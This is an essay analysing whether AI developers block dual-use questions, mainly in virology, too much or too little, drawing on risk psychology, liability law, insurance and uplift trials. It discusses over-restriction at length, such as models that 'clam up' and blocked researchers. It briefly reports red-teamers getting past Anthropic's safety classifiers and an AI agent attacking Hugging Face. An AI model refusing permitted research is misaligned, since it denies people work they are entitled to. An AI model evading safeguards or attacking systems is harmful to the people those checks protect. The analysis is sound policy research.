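The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants — but not so keen on praise* reports on a study by Nielsen and Moynihan in which performance data made elected officials more willing to hold bureaucrats responsible, but only when the data showed poor results. Staff at an AI developer could therefore focus on the figures their managers see to avoid blame, much as workers in Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory focus on measured tasks to earn bonuses.

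Weaver adds that people who want to avoid blame pass decisions to others and give up their own discretion. A reviewer at an AI company might prefer to follow a fixed rule against a whole topic rather than judge whether a particular virologist should get an answer. Such a rule would restrict specialists too much and might miss dangerous topics that nobody had thought to list.

### Reading the odds and learning them from experience

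The under-restriction view relies on a different set of experiments. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students choices between gambles. One choice was between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32 points. The gamble loses slightly more on average, 3.2 points. Half of the students read these odds. The others saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see an outcome, before making one choice for real money.

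Of the students who read the odds, 64% took the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who learned from pressing the buttons. The rest gambled. If the certain loss stands for the daily loss from blocked requests and the gamble for answering them, a majority chose to restrict only in the group that read the odds.

Most of the button-pressers stopped too early. They typically pressed about 15 times, or about seven times per button, and an outcome with a 10% chance fails to appear in seven presses 48% of the time. Across the six problems, 78% of the students saw the rare outcome less often than expected from its true odds.

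Later research confirmed the gap but found it was smaller on average. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) analysed more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. The average difference between readers and samplers was 9.7 percentage points. It was about 20 points when one option was safe, as in the example above, and by the same measure it nearly disappeared when both options were risky. The largest cause was sampling error. When people could decide when to stop sampling, they missed at least one possible outcome in 36% of trials.

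Researchers disagree about whether anything besides sampling error makes people underweight rare events. Wulff and colleagues found that some of the description-experience gap remained after they had almost eliminated sampling error. Glöckner, Hilbig and colleagues, in *The reversed description-experience gap*, found that the pattern reversed once they controlled for sampling biases. This disagreement matters less for AI developers because they cannot eliminate sampling error. A student in an experiment can reduce it by pressing the button a hundred more times, but a developer can only wait for attacks, and a very rare one will probably not appear however carefully the developer watches.

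Doctors have the same difficulty with vaccine side effects. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, calculate that if a vaccine causes seizures in 2 of every 10,000 children, a doctor would have to vaccinate 3,466 children to have an even chance of seeing one. Parents who read the leaflet may therefore worry more than the doctor. At an AI company, the people who write threat models are like the parents, and support staff who handle thousands of harmless conversations are like the doctor. The company could restrict too much knowledge or too little, depending on whom its leaders listen to.

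### How an organisation drifts

In 1997 the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described how an organisation can move towards an accident without anyone deciding to take more risk. In his model, managers look for ways to cut costs and workers look for easier ways to do their jobs. They quickly find out whether a change has saved money or effort, but not how much of the safety margin it has used up, because the limit of safe operation is usually invisible until someone crosses it. The organisation therefore drifts towards that limit through a series of sensible savings. Several departments may also use up the margin at once, each assuming that the others' precautions still work.

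Although this is a model of how accidents develop rather than an experiment, it describes the mechanism behind the under-restriction view more closely than the gambles do. For example, a product team might narrow a classifier because customers complained, and a sales team might get an exception for a large client. The company can see the benefit of both changes within days. If each team assumes that monitoring will catch whatever its own change lets through, nobody may notice that the monitoring team has also been cutting costs.

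Experience can also keep people too cautious. Hertwig and Wulff describe the hot-stove effect, named after a cat that sits on a hot stove lid and afterwards avoids cold ones too, so it never learns that most stoves are safe. Similarly, a developer that blocks virology questions after a scare doesn't learn what would have happened if it had answered them. Months without a disaster should therefore reduce caution most on topics where the model already answers some questions. On a topic that the developer blocks completely, pressure to loosen the restriction would have to come from complaints, or from seeing rivals answer the same questions without any disaster.

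### What should happen after a launch

Before launch, a developer knows about AI-assisted attacks mostly from written scenarios, expert warnings and tests. After launch, it gains experience, nearly all of it uneventful. If developers behave like the people in these experiments, their restrictions will probably be strict at launch, loosen with each month that passes without an incident, and tighten again after one.

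Hertwig and Wulff report several findings that fit this pattern. A warning carries more weight when it comes at the start of a series of decisions than when it follows safe experience. Young drivers who had a severe collision drove more carefully for at least two months. Their risky driving increased in the third month but stayed below its earlier level. A study of 1,300 settlements found that people moved away from a river after a major flood but moved back in the second generation. Caution lasted months in one case and decades in the other, so we can't use these findings to predict how fast it would fade at an AI developer.

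A month without a serious attack is weak evidence that the danger is lower than people feared, so some loosening would be reasonable. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer thinks the monthly chance of a serious attack is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. After a year without an attack, it should lower its estimate of the average monthly chance by only about 6%. If it loosened its restrictions by much more than that without other new evidence or a better classifier, it would be drifting. Logs that show few serious attempts at misuse, or studies that find little uplift, could justify a larger change.

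Complaints could produce the same pattern without changing how staff perceive the risk. One way to separate the two causes is to look at blocks that hardly anybody complains about. Developers would loosen those blocks too if months without an incident make staff less cautious, but would leave them unchanged if only complaints matter.

New models complicate the prediction, because a year without incident with a weak model is poor evidence about a stronger one. Each new model may also come with new threat models, so restrictions could tighten at every launch and loosen in between. It would be more worrying if a developer gave a much more capable model its predecessor's loosened settings, because the developer would then be judging the new model's risk by the old model's record.

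### From students to companies

Most of these experiments tested individuals, often students, with little at stake. In the 2004 gambles, losing 32 points cost a student 64 cents. An event counted as rare if its probability was 20% or less, and the rarest had a probability of 2.5%. A developer might have to block a request when the probability of harm is thousands of times lower than that. Wulff and colleagues found that the gap grew as events became rarer, at least when one option was safe, but the trend may not continue down to probabilities of one in a million.

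A more basic problem with applying these results to catastrophic misuse is that nobody knows the true odds of an AI-assisted epidemic. The experimenters knew the true odds in their studies, so they could tell whether people gave an event too much weight or too little. Hertwig and Wulff say that research on the gap has nothing to offer when people have neither experience of a risk nor a description of its probabilities. A threat model may describe the outcome vividly without giving trustworthy odds. If a safety team is very worried about such an attack, the experiments can't show whether the worry is justified or comes from probability neglect.

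Companies can also correct for individual biases by requiring staff to estimate probabilities, assigning someone to argue the other side, and writing down in advance what evidence would justify loosening a restriction. Sunstein expects market pressure to reduce probability neglect as well. That seems plausible only for losses that the company bears. Even then, companies do not always correct for bias, as Dessaint and Matray's study of firms near hurricanes showed.

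Developers' internal records would be better evidence than any experimental gamble. At launch, the people who set restrictions could record their estimate of the risk, then update it every few months, noting what they had learned and which restrictions they had changed. Comparing the estimates with the changes would show whether caution was fading faster than the evidence justified, but not whether the first estimate was too high or too low.

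## Law and economics: who pays for misuse and who gains from science

A company whose managers understand a harm can still give it too little weight if they know that other people will bear it. They may also know that other people will get most of their product's benefits.

If someone used a model to plan an attack, most of the victims would never have dealt with the developer, so they would not have agreed to any terms and could not have protected themselves by choosing a safer supplier. Tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, is supposed to make the developer pay for their losses, but it does this badly for the largest harms.

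### Losses larger than the firm

A firm cannot lose more than it owns, so once a possible loss exceeds the value of its assets, it has no financial reason to care whether the loss is two or a hundred times that amount. Lawyers call someone who cannot pay a court's award "judgment-proof". The economist Steven Shavell analysed how this affects safety in a 1986 article, *The Judgment Proof Problem*.

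Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* gives an example in which a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a $200 billion catastrophe and can choose one of three safety regimes. The last two columns below follow from those figures, assuming the developer always has to pay as much as it can.

| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected loss | Society's expected loss |
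|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $2 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $1 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $200 million |

The developer's total cost is lowest under the basic regime, at $60 million including the expected loss, while society's is lowest under the comprehensive regime, at $400 million. The developer counts only a fortieth of the harm, so its b in the earlier formula is 0.025.

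A catastrophe could cost far more than an AI developer could pay. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. A developer worth $1 trillion could pay at most a sixteenth of that. But this limit, known as the judgment-proof problem, matters only when the harm exceeds the firm's assets. A developer with $5 billion could pay for a $1 billion disaster in full, so it would have good reason to fear one.

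### Tracing an attack to a model

To make the developer pay, victims would usually have to prove negligence, meaning that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. If the developer skipped a safety test, the victims would have to show that the test would have led it to hold the model back or add a safeguard. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that this will often be too difficult, because nobody can trace cause and effect inside a model.

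Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement when it would leave a whole class of victims with nothing. If a manufacturer gave no warning, judges may presume that the victim would have heeded one. Courts also changed the usual rules of proof for people with cancers caused by asbestos, who otherwise could hardly have won against any single manufacturer. This weakens Weil's objection for common injuries. I expect the objection still largely applies to a single biological attack, because courts could rely on group statistics in the asbestos cases only because so many people were injured.

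The difficulty of proof also affects how developers behave before any attack. A developer can log what users ask if it runs a model on its own servers but not if it publishes the weights, so victims will find it harder to show that an attacker used a published model. This gives developers a legal reason to publish the weights, which is the riskier kind of release, although under a negligence rule that choice might count as careless.

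Fear of lawsuits can also discourage research into misuse. If a developer finds that its model helps attackers, victims' lawyers can use the finding to show that the developer knew of the danger, and a court may add punitive damages. A record of thorough testing can also help the developer prove reasonable care, but Ramakrishnan expects that, overall, liability will discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. If so, lawsuits worsen the measurability asymmetry, because developers leave some harms uncounted to avoid legal risk.

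### Competition and insurance

Friedman argues that competition adds to the pressure, because a firm that moves money and computing power from new capabilities to safety may fall behind rivals that do not. Each firm therefore cuts corners, even if all of them would prefer to slow down. Friedman quotes Elon Musk, who said he had held back on AI and humanoid robots until he concluded that they would arrive with or without him. Anthropic has also told investors that extra safety testing could affect its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

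Firms do sometimes slow down despite competition. Sellers (2026) reports, in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?*, that in November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model and asked for mandatory checks on AI. A cautious firm can lose business to its rivals, so it has good reason to ask for rules that bind them too.

Insurance could in principle make a rare, severe harm as visible to a developer as a lost customer. An insurer that covered the whole loss would base its premium on the probability of that loss, and the developer would see the premium in its accounts every year. A safeguard that lowered the risk would then save the developer money at once.

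Insurers may be unable to sell such a policy for the worst cases. In its share prospectus of October 2026, Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident may exceed the capacity of any single insurer and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The company also said that its current insurance may not be sufficient (Zeballos-Roig 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Its insurance has already failed to fully cover a much more ordinary loss, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

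Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves against shareholders' lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks such an incident is. The point about capacity is still plausible, given losses on the scale of the pandemic. If an insurer covers losses only up to a limit, its premium reflects only the harm below that limit. Because an insurer pays for attacks but earns nothing from cures, it would probably press for more blocking of the harms it covers.

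### Who gets the value of a cure

So far the economics suggests that developers restrict too little, but that argument often leaves out the benefits, which also go largely to outsiders.

Suppose a vaccine lab pays $1,000 a year for access to a model. The model's help raises the chance of a successful vaccine by one percentage point, and the vaccine would be worth $40 million to patients, so the expected benefit is $400,000. If the developer blocks the lab and the lab cancels, the developer loses $1,000 and patients lose the expected $400,000. The developer's revenue is 1/400 of the expected benefit, so *a* in the earlier formula is 0.0025 for this lab.

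These figures are invented, and the share will vary widely. A drug company with a patent can collect more of a vaccine's value than a university can, and may pay more for a model that helps. But a subscription price does not rise with the number of lives a discovery saves. Ramakrishnan expects the gap to be large for AI models because they are a general-purpose technology, like computers or the internet, and such technologies are especially likely to benefit people who never pay for them.

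### When liability makes a model clam up

Some scholars want to replace negligence with strict liability, under which a developer would pay for the harm its model caused however careful it had been. This might solve the problem of uncounted harm, because the developer would bear the full cost of every harmful answer it could pay for. But it would still receive only part of the benefit of good answers, so with b at 1 and a below 1, it would restrict too much.

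Ramakrishnan considers a developer deciding how freely its model should discuss safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer were liable whenever a user relied on the answer for self-harm, it might make the model "clam up" far more often than is good for users. The same rule would make the developer liable if its model taught programming so well that a beginner learned to break into a cryptocurrency wallet.

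Liability affects which questions a model answers and whether a company serves consumers or only businesses, as well as whether the company stays in business. Defenders of strict liability can argue that a business should close if it cannot pay for the damage it does, but a valuable product can fail that test. Ramakrishnan thinks liability probably drove some vaccines off the market or reduced their production, and cites research finding that vaccine development flourished after legislators shielded manufacturers.

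Shavell and Weil propose a better solution, which combines strict liability with subsidies for beneficial activities. In principle, this makes developers account for both the harms and the benefits of their models. But a general grant, however large, doesn't change the decision about each answer, because a developer still takes on liability when its model answers a virologist and gains almost nothing by answering. Ramakrishnan concludes that only a subsidy tied to particular capabilities in particular circumstances would work, and doubts that legislators could design or run one.

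Strict liability might also apply only to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens without human help. Few people have a legitimate need for that, so the loss would be smaller. But it is hard to decide where the category ends. Ramakrishnan asks whether it would include finding weaknesses in complex software, or in simple software, since both skills contribute to a cyberattack. The scientist's question about viral proteins and antibodies raises the same problem in biology.

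Ramakrishnan therefore prefers negligence, because the developer pays only if its decision to answer was unjustified. If courts judged this accurately, the developer's interest would match society's. But a jury would see the victims of an attack and not the patients whom a stricter model would have failed, so verdicts could have the same asymmetry. Ramakrishnan accepts that legal costs and mistaken verdicts could make even negligence too strict, and suggests that judges dismiss more doubtful claims early.

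Negligence doesn't fully solve the judgment-proof problem either. It gives a developer an extra reason to be careful, since reasonable care can free it from liability. But in the $5 billion example, the basic regime and the risk of ruin together cost the developer an expected $60 million, so it would never spend more than that to escape liability. It would buy the advanced regime if courts accepted that as reasonable care, but not the comprehensive one, which costs $200 million.

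### Both sides at once

The table combines the two halves of the argument by comparing the vaccine lab with an ordinary consumer, for the developer with $5 billion under strict liability. The developer counts a four-hundredth of the benefit for the lab and half for the consumer. Each cell shows how far the developer's threshold is from the one that would be best for society.

| Harm, and how often courts trace it to the developer | Consumer | Vaccine lab |
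|---|---|---|
| $1 billion, always | 2 times too strict | 400 times too strict |
| $1 billion, one time in 20 | 10 times too lax | 20 times too strict |
| $200 billion, always | 20 times too lax | 10 times too strict |
| $200 billion, one time in 20 | 400 times too lax | 2 times too lax |

With these figures, the developer is too strict with the lab in every case except the one that best describes a biological attack, where the harm is enormous and courts rarely trace it. The developer is too lax with consumers unless the harm is moderate and courts always find the culprit.

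The table covers only court awards and revenue. Much of the disagreement among economists and lawyers is about how much the other pressures on a developer add to these.

### Reputation and customers

Ramakrishnan cites studies finding that the risk of reputational harm from litigation deters companies more than the money they might have to pay. That helps explain how b could exceed 1 for a moderate harm, but a firm ruined by a catastrophe has no further reputation to lose. If nobody knows which model the attacker used, the reputational damage may fall on the whole industry. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that Anthropic has told investors a serious incident with another company's model could hurt its own business. That gives Anthropic a reason to want careful rivals, but it also means that careful firms bear some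 of the harm from a careless firm's mistakes.

A related argument is that the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face made safety commercially valuable. Companies saw an AI agent attack another business, so developers now have more reason to spend on preventing such incidents. This seems right for incidents that customers fear could happen to them. A bank might pay more for an agent that stays under control, but it has no similar reason to pay for a model that refuses to help a bioterrorist on another continent. The argument also implies that spending will fall if incidents become rare, even if the danger remains.

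### Lawsuits and regulation

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The plaintiffs rely on California's unfair competition law and allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, such as computer systems. They also say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that a day later no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response.

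Because the groups want a court order rather than damages, the suit avoids the judgment-proof problem. The companies' assets do not matter, and nobody has to wait for a catastrophe. But a freeze would stop a better model for vaccine researchers along with a more dangerous one for attackers, and no developer or patient group before the court would have the lost research as its main interest. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the break-in at Hugging Face and then lists other incidents that investigators had already traced. Lawyers tend to begin with harms they can document, which gives developers more reason to prevent those harms than to prevent an epidemic that has not happened.

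Lawsuits may change behaviour before any ruling. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and in September asked a judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Bot Mutiny relays a Reuters report that OpenAI paused training its most capable models after that filing and said it would not resume until it had more safeguards. The timing suggests that the suit influenced the pause, though OpenAI had other reasons for caution that autumn.

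Plaintiffs can also sue a company for being too careful. In another case from September, plaintiffs accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The alleged victims are paying subscribers. Future patients might lose much more from a slowdown, but they would struggle to prove any loss in court.

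Regulators can act without tracing an attack or waiting for one, so regulation covers harms that lawsuits miss. Ramakrishnan considers regulation urgent and wants government bodies or neutral experts to check how developers investigate and reduce risk before release. So far, laws in California and New York require developers to disclose their precautions against catastrophic misuse. Rules can go out of date quickly. Friedman's example is a rule that requires audits only above a certain model size, and so misses smaller models that later become just as dangerous. Regulators don't profit from cures either, and the research on drug trials shows that they can be too strict or too lenient.

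### A disaster that includes the developer

Another reply is that even selfish managers at AI developers have a reason to prevent the worst outcome, because an AI that killed everyone would kill them too.

AI developers have a selfish reason to prevent a catastrophe that would kill them too, but it is much weaker than society's reason. Suppose a manager would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of death for $1,000. A purely selfish manager would then approve a release with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone for any bonus above $1,000. If 8 billion people each wanted $1,000 to bear that risk, the total would be $8 trillion. Fear for their own lives also gives developers a reason to prevent only the disasters that could reach their own staff. An attack that killed a million people in one region might leave all the staff safe and the company in business.

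A more interesting version of this reply is that developers would perhaps act well if they knew the risk, but they err because nobody can predict what a new model will do. If so, making them pay more would not help them learn which requests to block. Better research might, and it could correct either too much restriction or too little.

### Correcting one side or both

Friedman proposes shared residual liability to address the judgment-proof problem. If a developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all of it, the other leading developers would have to cover the rest. The proposal follows the American system of guaranty associations, in which solvent insurers pay a failed insurer's claims. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, under a formula that might include its computing power, model size and AI revenue.

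Victims would recover more, and developers would have a reason to watch one another. They might agree on safety practices, pay for outside audits or share tools that make models safer. But a firm might take more risks if its rivals had to pay for the consequences. Friedman would limit this by making rivals pay only after the responsible firm had used up its own assets. The proposal depends on courts finding somebody liable, so it doesn't help with attacks that nobody can trace.

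Computing power, model size and revenue are easy to measure, but none of them measures the quality of a developer's safeguards. A firm that built a much better classifier would owe as much as before, unless the formula also included some test of safeguards. The proposal also corrects only how developers count harms, not how they count benefits. Suppose ten developers with $5 billion each acted together to reduce their joint losses from the $200 billion catastrophe. They would count a quarter of the harm instead of a fortieth. If courts always traced the attack, the threshold for consumers would improve from 20 times too lax to 2 times, but the threshold for the vaccine lab would worsen from 10 times too strict to 100 times. Rivals would have no reason to object to a developer blocking virologists, since this lowers their own risk and may send them customers.

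A legal shield like the one for vaccine makers would make developers more willing to help researchers, but it would also remove one of the few financial reasons they have to stop attackers.

A policy that corrects both sides has to make developers give more weight to harm in general, and more weight to benefit where they now weigh it least. Verified access might make this more practical than Ramakrishnan expects, because developers that run such schemes already know which users are researchers. A government or charity could pay them for each approved lab they serve, while liability or regulation became stricter for everyone else. Unlike a general grant, the payment would be tied to the particular use. It would still miss researchers who fail the checks or never apply, and whoever set the payment would have to estimate what the research was worth.

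## Attempts to measure misuse risk and lost research

The chance of a catastrophe is harder to measure than lost research, although people who worry about over-restriction often say that nobody can measure lost research. Researchers could learn how much a restriction delays work by comparing laboratories that face it with laboratories that do not, but nobody seems to have tried. No experiment can show how many people will attempt a biological attack in the next ten years, or how many of them will succeed.

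Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) concedes that the risk of AI helping people build such weapons "cannot be quantified in a way that is grounded in solid real-world statistics". The company therefore set a qualitative goal of finding the most likely routes from its model to a weapon and putting significant obstacles in them. It added that it did not have to take measures whose drawbacks were out of proportion to their benefits. Without a number for the benefit, nobody can check whether a measure meets that standard.

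### From a test score to a death

A high test score suggests that a model has dangerous knowledge. For that knowledge to lead to a death, it has to make somebody more capable of carrying out an attack, and that person then has to attempt one and succeed.

Many test scores are available. For example, experts averaged 0.22 on a test of practical virology, while Claude Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5, scored 0.56, according to Anthropic's June 2026 report on the model. Trials with human participants provide some data on uplift, but there is very little data on the later steps.

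Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, put those later steps into one equation:

Expected harm per year = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from a successful attack. AI's contribution is the expected harm with the model minus the expected harm without it. For cybercrime, Anterola and colleagues could start from an estimate of about $500 billion in annual losses, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. For biology, they found too little evidence to support a number. Serious biological attacks are too rare to provide a similar estimate of yearly losses, whereas criminals attack computers every day.

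Deciding what to restrict also requires knowing how much of AI's contribution a safeguard removes. Anthropic has some evidence from an early test of its classifiers, in which people tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 testers who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got answers to all eight, after an average of about 50 hours' work. The classifiers Anthropic later gave to customers were smaller and had a lower target for false positives, and the company warned that they might be easier to get past.

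### Trials of uplift

The trials of 2025 and 2026 differ most in what they asked people to do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) put novices in a real laboratory run by the research group Active Site. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer. In the other trials, people wrote plans for attacks. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these, which Amazon ran on one of its own models. Anthropic ran two smaller ones, and Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes another.

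| Trial | Participants | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, laboratory work | 153 novices | Mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | 5.2% finished the core tasks with models, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues, computer tasks | 57 novices | 2025 models, including o3 and Claude Opus 4 | 4.16 times as accurate with models |
| Gupta and colleagues, plans on paper | 527 non-experts, about 140 of them in biology | An Amazon model before its release | No material uplift in biology |
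| Anthropic, biology plans on paper | 15 people in five teams | Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps |
| Anthropic, chemistry plans on paper | 10 chemists, three of them without the model | Mythos 5 (June 2026) | "Significant uplift" over the three |
| Reflection, biology plans on paper | A small number of novices | Beam and Kimi K3 (November 2026) | No statistically significant result |

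Novices using AI models did far better in the computer-based trial but no better in the laboratory trial, although the two trials used many of the same models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against comparing such figures directly, because written tests, computer tasks and laboratory work measure different things. A person can copy a correct answer from a chatbot, but laboratory work also requires skills they still have to learn, such as keeping cells alive.

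The laboratory trial is the most informative because its outcomes were living cells and working DNA instead of experts' grades. Participants had eight weeks to grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus, with no instructions beyond the goal. These tasks stand in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Only four of 77 people with models and five of 76 without them completed all three. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. People with models reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps more often than people without them. Pooling the data from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models raised the chance of completing the core sequence of tasks by 32%, with a plausible range from a 31% reduction to a 135% increase.

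Before the results came out, experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of people would succeed without models and 27% with them. They overestimated both how easy the work was and how much AI would help. This is only one forecast about one trial, but developers rely on similar expert judgement when they write threat models, so the error gives some support to the view that they restrict too much.

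Uplift is also only one factor in misuse risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that without AI somebody makes a competent attempt to start a pandemic once every ten years, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 30 million people. The expected toll is 3,000 deaths a year. A model that raised the chance of success by 32% would add about 1,000 deaths a year, and one that raised it by 135% would add about 4,000. If the 32% model also tripled the number of attempts, an effect no trial can measure, it would add about 9,000.

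Amazon's participants had some training in a relevant subject. Those in the biology trial each played a lone attacker with $7,500 to spend. Some wrote a plan with the model, others used only a search engine, and some of the search-only group later revised their plans with the model's help. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones involved the model. Amazon counted uplift as material only if there was a statistically significant rise of at least 10% of a score's scale, both in plans written with the model and in plans revised with it. A real but smaller improvement would not have met this demanding standard. Amazon had a commercial reason to want a negative result, but it reported material uplift for radiological weapons and says it fixed the problem before wider release.

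Reflection has much weaker support for its conclusion that neither its Beam model nor Kimi K3, a Chinese model, gives novices material uplift. Its trial compared the two models, but a small trial without significant results cannot establish that conclusion. Two models that both helped novices a great deal could also have produced similar results.

In August 2026, Anthropic said its assessments showed that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", meaning capabilities the actor could not find anywhere else. Its published trials support a more cautious claim. Each of the five biology teams included a PhD biologist and rated its own uplift, and Anthropic describes no team that worked without the model. Every plan still had critical gaps when reviewers tested it. The company also relied on expert testers, two of whom rated the model at least as good as a knowledgeable specialist.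 Anthropic says it is hard to say with full confidence whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training, and applies the stricter protections as if it could.

Negative results for novices don't rule out danger from experts. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, state programmes may gain less from a model in relative terms because they already have specialists, but a small improvement could matter more in a well-equipped laboratory. Anthropic cites an American intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical programmes. Researchers cannot recruit such programmes for trials. Safeguards may also do less to stop them, since a determined state would, in Anthropic's view, have a significant chance of obtaining the unrestricted model, for instance by stealing its weights.

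### An estimate of 100,000 deaths a year

The forum post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* estimates how many people would die if developers published the weights of models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. The post, written soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, puts the expected toll at around 100,000 more deaths a year than if nobody published such weights and closed models had strong safeguards.

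The estimate starts from COVID-19, which killed around 30 million people. The author thinks open models would raise the chance of a similar pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1% per year". An added chance of 0.1% gives 30,000 expected deaths a year, and reaching 100,000 with pandemics the size of COVID-19 would take about 0.33%. The author also expects a few pandemics to be far deadlier than COVID-19, and fears that one well-publicised attack could inspire others, as happens with mass shootings. The post does not say how much each of these factors adds to the estimate.

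The 0.1% is a judgement. It could reflect, for example, one attempt a year with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, or one every ten years with a 1 in 100 chance. One reader asked how the author had arrived at the figure and thought it too low. Another argued that terrorists already have cheap ways to do enormous damage and rarely use them. The author agreed that the small number of potential bioterrorists greatly reduces the risk, but could not rule out a few slightly competent attempts. The toll would be 10,000 if the added chance were ten times lower, and a million if it were ten times higher.

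Even so, the estimate can help judge a restriction. The author values the expected deaths at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and guesses that filtering virology data out of open models, or making them unlearn it, might cut the risk by half or two-thirds. Halving it would be worth $50 billion to $500 billion a year, or $5 billion to $50 billion if the estimate is ten times too high. A developer that publishes an open model without filtering is therefore probably restricting too little, unless the lost research is worth billions.

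The author nevertheless thinks publishing the weights probably does more good than harm, because it helps outside researchers study how to keep AI under human control. In the author's calculation, that benefit outweighs 100,000 expected deaths a year, though nobody has measured the benefit either.

### What anyone knows about lost research

No comparable estimate seems to exist for projects delayed, hours lost or discoveries missed because of restrictions. The evidence is mostly testimony. The Lassa fever researcher who tried three chatbots does not say how long it took to find one that helped, so the block may have delayed the work by an afternoon or by several weeks. Nobody has yet tested whether the resulting epitopes work as a vaccine. Testimony is also a poor sample, because people with a grievance are more likely to write a post than people whose work went smoothly.

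Developers have measured some of the benefits that a restriction could remove. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* reports that Claude designed proteins to attach to 15 targets and succeeded with 14. This task is an early part of drug design and has historically taken a specialist weeks or months per target.

In an exercise in the June 2026 report on Mythos 5, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered fungus. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. If being blocked reduced that saving by even a tenth, a biologist would lose four to nine working days on a single project. No team worked without AI for comparison, so the saving is only the graders' estimate.

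Anthropic treated this exercise as its strongest piece of evidence that the model might help create new biological weapons. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist outperformed all three teams that had one, which suggests that the model can replace scarce expertise. An attacker might use it this way, but so might a legitimate biologist, who would lose that help if blocked. Anthropic used the result only to assess the danger.

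Most blocked researchers can still use a fallback or another company's model, so their loss is the difference between the model they want and the one they get. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measured such a difference outside biology in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). METR randomly gave participants either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and had them spend eight hours making an AI training program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, which is 1.8 times as fast. The effect in biology could be larger or smaller, but the same method would work there.

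### Is the laboratory the bottleneck?

*Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a post by an anonymous biologist, argues that experiments, not a shortage of thinking, limit progress in biology. The perfect drug for a disease may exist among 10⁶⁰ possible molecules, but in the biologist's view even a superhuman intelligence could not find it efficiently by reasoning, without slow experiments on living things. Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI developers, sponsored the post, which relies partly on essays by the company's founders.

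If the biologist is right, AI advice is less useful to scientists and attackers alike. For example, if planning took a tenth of a project's time and laboratory work the rest, a model that made planning instantaneous would shorten the project by only 10%, whether the goal was a vaccine or a weapon. In the earlier rule for blocking, dividing both the benefit B and the harm H by ten leaves B/H unchanged, so the best threshold stays the same. Mistakes in either direction matter less. The biologist uses the argument to play down the danger, yet also writes that these models have the potential to save millions of lives.

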